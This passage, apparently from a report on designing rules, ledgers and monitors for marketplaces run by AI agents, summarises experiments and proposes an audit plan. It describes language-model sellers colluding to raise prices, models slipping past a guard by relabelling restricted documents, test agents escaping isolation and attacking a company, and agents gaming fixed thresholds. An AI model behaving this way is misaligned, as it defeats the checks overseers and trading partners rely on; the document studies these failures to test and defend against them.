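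### Imperfect monitoring

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) divides sanctioning into five jobs, which different people or programs can do. A detector notices conduct that a norm covers, an evaluator decides whether it was a breach and which sanction fits, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether the sanction changed anything, and a legislator revises the norms. This controller differs from the one in the market experiment, which applied sanctions.

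They also developed a language for writing sanctions as separate rules. In their example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and is not in an emergency, Bob must fine her within two seconds or face removal from the system. Bob's duty matters in a marketplace, where the operator might prefer not to fine its largest customer.

Even a diligent monitor misses some actions. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* proposes that monitors reconstruct them. For example, if the supplier had 90 units on Friday and none on Monday, and the carrier collected nothing, a monitor would infer that the goods left some other way. This raises *p*, but it can also raise the chance of a false accusation. A fire in the warehouse would leave the same evidence, so the supplier should have a chance to explain before it pays.

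Agents can game fixed limits. If the marketplace penalises carriers only after three late notices in a month, a carrier can send two every month without penalty. Charging 45 for each late notice removes the incentive to stay just below the limit. For conduct that needs a threshold, such as market concentration, the marketplace can add occasional audits that use other evidence. The paper on the market experiment acknowledges that firms may game its thresholds and proposes testing the institution for such loopholes.

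The number of firms also affects how much monitoring a market needs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model sellers raised prices by 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. In Garra's experiment, adding a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level lowered prices more than the hidden penalty did. A marketplace with few suppliers may therefore achieve more by admitting new ones than by raising its fines. The market experiment had only two firms, so it can't show how much sanctions would add in a market with ten.

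### Paths back to good standing

A firm that has already lost everything has little reason to start complying. A GPT-5 Mini firm in the market experiment was nearly in this position. According to a notice it received, by round 25 it had paid 3,028 in fines, its penalty rate was 100% of profits, and it had no recent rounds without a violation. Under the terms of the notice, two clean rounds would bring relief.

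The institution had several ways to end or reduce a sanction. Warnings and suspensions expired after a set time. A fined firm could also earn a credit through two rounds of recovery and use it to lower its fine by one level. It could hold up to three credits, which lost their value over time. Firms earned only 30 credits in 90 runs and used 24, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether credits helped.

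Forgiveness lowers *S*, which can undo deterrence. Suppose a supplier faces a sanction of 300 for diverting stock, at *p* = 0.4, and the marketplace refunds half after five honest orders. The expected loss falls from 120 to 60, and a supplier could profit by diverting stock, behaving well for five orders and starting again. It would be safer for the marketplace to keep the money and restore the supplier's access and reputation over time. Any suspension then counts towards *S* only for as long as it lasts. A second diversion soon after the first should also carry a larger sanction, like the rising fines in the experiment.

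### Matching rules to ways of binding

The firms can combine all three methods. Instructions take almost no effort to give, so every agent should receive the rules that apply to it, even if a block or a sanction also enforces them. The table gives the main method for each kind of rule in the delivery.

| Kind of rule | Example | Main way of binding | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit that a program can check | The buyer's agent may not order above 1,000 | Block the order | A record of attempts, and a person who can approve exceptions |
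| A limit on who can change a commitment | Only the buyer can release the carrier | Treat other releases as void | A message telling the sender why nothing changed |
| A duty to send a message | The carrier reports a delay within four hours | Sanction the firm for each breach | A working login and a reminder before the deadline |
| A duty to bring about a physical result | The truck arrives by Wednesday | Sanction the firm | An exception for closures announced after departure |
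| A ban on a profitable breach that is hard to detect | The supplier may not divert the stock | Block through an independent warehouse, if one is available | Otherwise, a deposit of at least Δπ/*p* |
| A ban on an act that nobody can undo | The warehouse may not release goods to an unknown truck | Block the release | A safe fallback and a quick appeal |
| A ban on coordination between competitors | Suppliers may not divide up the buyers | Sanction the firms, with an explanation | Evidence beyond the published thresholds, and more suppliers |
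| A standard that requires judgement | The carrier looks for a reasonable detour | Instruct the agent | Review by a person if a dispute arises |

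## Testing what the institution guarantees

Suppose the firms put their rules into software and run 100 test purchases, and the ledger never records a false delivery. The ledger's checks may have stopped every false report, or the carrier's agent may never have sent one. If the carrier installs another model next month, a guarantee that came from the checks will still hold, but one that depended on the old model may not.

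### Changing the rules and the agents separately

To tell the two apart, a tester holds one fixed and changes the other. Suppose a confirmed road closure extends the deadline by two days, and the carrier's agent receives a false report of a closure. The firms could test two versions of the ledger with two agents:

| | Agent that checks the report | Agent that believes the report |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger accepts the carrier's message as proof | The deadline stays on Wednesday | The deadline wrongly moves to Friday |
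| Ledger requires confirmation from the road authority | The deadline stays on Wednesday | The ledger refuses the extension, and the deadline stays on Wednesday |

A firm that tested only the careful agent would find both ledgers equally good. With the ledger that requires confirmation, the deadline is right whichever agent is used, so the guarantee comes from the institution, whereas with the ledger that accepts the carrier's message alone, a correct deadline depends on the agent's caution.

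*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared the two kinds of change directly. In one task, several agents each held a few of the 16 clues needed to find an answer. With the same number of model calls, a small Llama model with rules for sharing and checking clues beat a much larger model without those rules by 58 percentage points. A better reasoner can't use a clue it never receives, just as a more capable carrier agent can't plan around the buyer's full loading bay if it hasn't been told about it.

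Han also adds a useful control, which keeps the procedure but breaks the information it depends on. The gain that the rule itself deserves credit for is then:

(score with the working rule − score without it) − (score with the broken rule − score without it)

In a simulation where some agents misreported for private gain, auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 0.265 to 0.535. When audits could not reveal whether a report was false, sanctions brought no improvement at any of the four levels tested. The market experiment with fines had no comparable control, such as sending the same notices and fines to firms at random.

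Sometimes a guarantee depends on both the institution and the agents in it. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had three agents contribute to a shared target and varied only the rule about who is eliminated if they fall short. Across seven models and 33,924 games, changing the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. But eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule with Gemini 3 Pro (9% eliminated) and the most dangerous with Claude Haiku 4.5 (58%). The only finding about the ranking of rules that held for every model was that eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 situations.

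*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) found a similar dependence on the model with agents organised like historical governments. A review system based on Tang dynasty China completed 88.2% of tasks with MiniMax M2.5, the best result for that model, but 21.6% with Kimi K2.5 and 27.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the trading simulations in *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), changing only the rules mattered about as much as large differences between model families. But a good result with one model is still weak evidence that the same rules will work with another, as with the policy on who may release a promise.

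### A settlement with replaceable agents

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) changed the rules and the agents in turn within one simulated mining settlement, Copperhollow. Its physical world is deterministic, so a mine support fails when its load passes a threshold. The institution records the accepted history in an append-only ledger, from which nobody can remove entries. When an inhabitant attempts an act, the institution checks it against the state of the world, whatever the inhabitant believes, and either accepts it or refuses it with a machine-readable reason.

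The researchers fixed five properties before they began changing the agents:

1. There is a single accepted history, which no agent can split or redefine.
2. The institution refuses every invalid attempt and gives a reason.
3. The ledger alone is enough to work out who has which duties, even if an agent loses its memory.
4. The institution never accepts the same piece of work twice.
5. It never accepts a claim that a duty is complete if the world's own record contradicts the claim.

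The delivery needs all five, especially when the carrier replaces its agent.

#### The same agents under different rules

The inhabitants in the experiments on rules were simple programs with no language model. Saboteurs cut the supports of mine faces at night, the faces collapsed days later, and a tribunal had to determine the cause. The tribunal did not look closely for tool marks on a face that people already believed was failing. But it could not distinguish an alarm that had appeared overnight from one that had stood for weeks, so it often missed the marks and blamed an innocent inhabitant.

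One added rule made each warning carry the reading it had replaced. The tribunal could now see that an alarm was sudden and examine the face. On 107 verdicts about sabotaged faces, the results were:

| | Correct | Unexplained | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

The number of unexplained cases didn't change, so the tribunal wasn't just becoming more cautious. Results improved at six of the 11 random starting points and stayed the same at the other five. The researchers already knew that the repair worked at one starting point, so the other ten are the better test. At those ten, false accusations fell from 39 to 4.

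Marsden and colleagues then damaged the evidence in several ways. When half or more of the warnings lost the added information, false accusations rose back to 39. The tribunal reached as many verdicts as before, and one routine health indicator improved. Only a count of sudden alarms revealed the fault, falling from 35 to zero. A marketplace that monitors how many disputes it settles, and how decisively, could miss the same kind of failure.

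Weak evidence also led to false accusations when the tribunal could rely on what inhabitants believed. With all tool marks unreadable, it made 60 false accusations in 102 cases. Without access to those beliefs, it made none and left every case unexplained. But access to beliefs helped in nine of 11 starting points when the researchers supplied a truthful eyewitness. Similarly, if the tracking record fails, the firms should record the cause of a delay as unknown unless somebody, such as the driver, saw what happened.

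#### The same rules with different agents

For the other half of the work, the institution stayed fixed while five inhabitants carried out duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. The researchers changed them in four main ways:

| Change | Effect on behaviour | What reached the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired: removed the filter on which observations become lasting beliefs | Stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted acts fell from about 17 to 6 a week | No invalid attempts |
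| Restarted: shut the agents down in the middle of a task and started fresh sessions | Accepted work resumed 20 simulated minutes after the shutdown | Duties to recover and chances to duplicate work |
| Replaced: used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Accepted acts in a quiet week rose from 16–18 to 321–429 | 2,581 claims of completed duties, all true |
| Deceived: told the agents about a batch of goods that never existed | Agents that accepted the claim made about 900 futile attempts per run | 5,455 invalid attempts |

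None of the five properties failed in any run. The institution rejected all 5,455 attempts that followed from the falsehood. It also preserved the agents' duties when the researchers restarted the language model, which had no saved memory and had to get all its information from the institution.

The institution protected the record but did not stop agents from wasting time. Agents set to distrust the source rejected the falsehood and made no futile attempts. The original agents also ignored refusals. When another agent had reserved something they needed, they retried about 41 times per run, while the language model tried between one and three times. In the delivery, an agent that keeps resending an invalid report leaves the ledger correct but may be too busy to send the notice that would save its firm 45.

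The researchers built the institution to refuse invalid acts, so one could object that its refusals prove little. They reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent and still have to test whether they do. This is a good answer for the restarts, where the ledger, the duties and the record of finished work all had to function together, but it is less convincing for the refusals, because nearly all of them tested the same check against the same nonexistent goods.

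### How to read a zero

If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. A common upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 trials, this bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends the rule but warns that "zero events detected" doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and that reviewers should also consider how thoroughly anyone looked for harm.

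If the claims were independent, finding no false ones among 2,581 puts an upper bound of 3/2,581, or about 0.12%, on how often that language model makes false claims in that settlement. The result isn't evidence that the check that rejects false claims works, because no false claim ever reached it. The check could have been broken throughout. Marsden and colleagues make the same distinction, calling this property "held" and the other four "load-tested".

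The 5,455 refusals did exercise a check, but the attempts were far from independent. They came from six runs and one falsehood, and the bound depends on which of these counts as a trial:

| Unit | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0 of 5,455 | 0.055% |
| Run | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Falsehood | 0 of 1 | 95% |

The last two bounds solve (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05 exactly, because 3/*n* is too rough for small samples. If a program always treats the same input in the same way, it makes most sense to count each falsehood as one trial, however often it is repeated. Thousands of repetitions show that the program doesn't fail under load, but not how it would handle a different falsehood. Reading its code and trying many kinds of falsehood would reveal more.

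Two methods can also produce zero violations for different reasons. In the delegation experiment by Abdullah X, there were no violations in 384 runs with a detailed written rule, and none in 384 runs with a guard that checked each action against the original restriction. Under the written rule, the models never attempted a violation. With the guard, they attempted violations in 51 runs, and the guard blocked them all. In 44 of those runs, the model then finished the task by a permitted route.

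The zero rate under the written rule is evidence about the models' behaviour, with an upper bound of 0.8% by the rule of three, or about 1% by the slightly more cautious method that X uses. The zero rate for the guard is evidence about blocking, but only 51 runs tested the guard, so the upper bound is about 6%. Both bounds assume that the runs are independent. They are probably too low, because the same scenarios recur with different models.

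A third set-up shows how easily a tester can overlook a faulty guard. This guard read the permission from a label that ordinary editing could change. In the 96 runs designed to expose the fault, it let through 22 violations, typically when a model relabelled a restricted document and then sent it out. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of these and Mistral Small 4 for the rest. A tester who used only GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would have recorded no violations. In the delivery, the equivalent fault would be a ledger that reads the deadline from a field the carrier's agent can edit.

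Finding no breaches is even weaker evidence if the monitor misses some. If it detects only 80% of breaches, the upper bound on the breach rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), so 300 clean trials support a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%.

### Limits of the settlement experiments

Copperhollow is a single designed world, and the researchers replaced its agents with only one language model. They ran most conditions for the agents three times. They stopped a trial with another model because it changed the pace of decisions about sixfold, so the trial would have varied both the model and the pace. They never changed the rules and the agents together, so they could have missed a failure that occurs only when a weak rule is combined with a particular model. They have published checksums and verification records, but not the software that others would need to rerun the tests.

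Most importantly, no capable agent was trying to bypass the institution. The deceived agents kept making the same mistake where the institution could detect it. An agent rewarded for getting a false delivery accepted would vary its attempts, look for an editable field or try to persuade a warehouse employee. An institution constrains only the acts that pass through it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes test agents that got around their intended isolation, coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and attacked an outside company.

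The settlement's record keeper was also honest by design. *Guardrails Between Agents* dropped that assumption in a simulated town whose agents belonged to three organisations. When one organisation kept the record honestly, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 offences by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation verified the record for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing in ten runs. Digital signatures alone did not reduce crime, because no rule used them to refuse or punish anything.

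All the agents in the town ran on one model, and two of the researchers had designed the shared-record system that did well. The result still matters for the delivery, because the company running the marketplace keeps the ledger and may also own a carrier. The three firms' own copies of their messages protect them only if somebody compares those copies with the ledger.

### An audit of the delivery

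The firms can test their institution in the following order. The early steps take little effort and catch faults that would make later results hard to interpret.

1. *State each guarantee as a count.* "The ledger accepts no false delivery report" requires two numbers: how many false reports it received and how many it accepted. Write down which rule is supposed to secure the guarantee.
2. *Check the rules on paper.* Run the consistency check with a road closure in every possible dialogue, and confirm that each agent can do what its role requires.
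3. *Run ordinary purchases.* An institution that refused everything would never accept a false delivery either, so count how many honest acts get through and how long they take.
4. *Send forbidden messages from a script.* Report goods that are still on the truck, report the same delivery twice, release the carrier in the supplier's name and order goods for 1,200. This exercises the checks without waiting for a language model to misbehave. If the ledger refuses 300 varied false reports that represent the lies it is likely to meet, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%.
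5. *Keep the rules and change the agents.* Repeat the delayed delivery with weak and strong models from several developers. Restart the carrier's agent with an empty memory after the road closes, and give it a false message that the buyer has accepted Friday. Log attempts separately from accepted acts.
6. *Keep the agents and change one rule.* Remove the confirmation of road closures, then restore it but feed it random answers. If results stay the same in both cases, the confirmation was not responsible for them, or no test purchase depended on it.
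7. *Change both.* Repeat the worst cases from the previous two steps together, since a rule may fail only with a particular model.
8. *Reward an agent for getting around the rules.* In an isolated copy of the marketplace, pay a capable agent for every false delivery that the ledger accepts. Watch for routes outside the ledger too, such as a direct message to the warehouse.
9. *Let the record keeper cheat.* Alter one entry and delete another, and see whether the firms notice by comparing the ledger with their own copies.

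The firms should rerun the script after every change to the software, and repeat the tests with live agents whenever somebody replaces a model or amends a rule. A new model can change an agent's timing as well as its behaviour, so an agent that used to send notice within minutes might start to miss the four-hour limit.

Suppose the script sends 300 false delivery reports, and the ledger accepts the 12 that give the right order number but the wrong warehouse. This pattern is more informative than the 4% average failure rate because it suggests that the rule for "delivery" never checks the address. A better carrier agent would hide the fault, and a larger fine would not fix it. The table lists other signs and the design step the firms should check first for each.

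| Warning sign | Likely fault | Design step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Once the road closes, every possible action breaks some norm | Two norms conflict | Turn written rules into structured norms |
| The firms agree on where the truck was but not on whether it delivered | No rule states which event counts as delivery | Specify institutional acts |
| False verdicts increase while the number of verdicts stays the same | Evidence has lost its source or history | Specify institutional acts |
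| No model ever sends the delay notice | The agent lacks a login or other access | Define roles and match them to capabilities |
| A restarted agent forgets a debt or delivers twice | The ledger omits a duty or earlier performance | Provide for commitments |
| Everyone complies, and one firm still rejects the outcome as unfair | The firms never agreed on what the rule was for | Choose rules by the values they serve |
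| The same notice counts as prompt in one port and late in another | A word has no agreed local meaning | Check how people in different places read the rules |
| Breaches disappear with one model and return with another | The norm depends on an instruction | Decide how to secure each norm |
| An agent repeats the same refused act hundreds of times | The agent ignores refusals, or the reason is unclear | Decide how to secure each norm |
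| The record keeper's own agents never lose a dispute | Nobody else verifies the ledger | Decide how to secure each norm |
| There are no breaches and no attempts | The tests never exercised the check | Test the whole |
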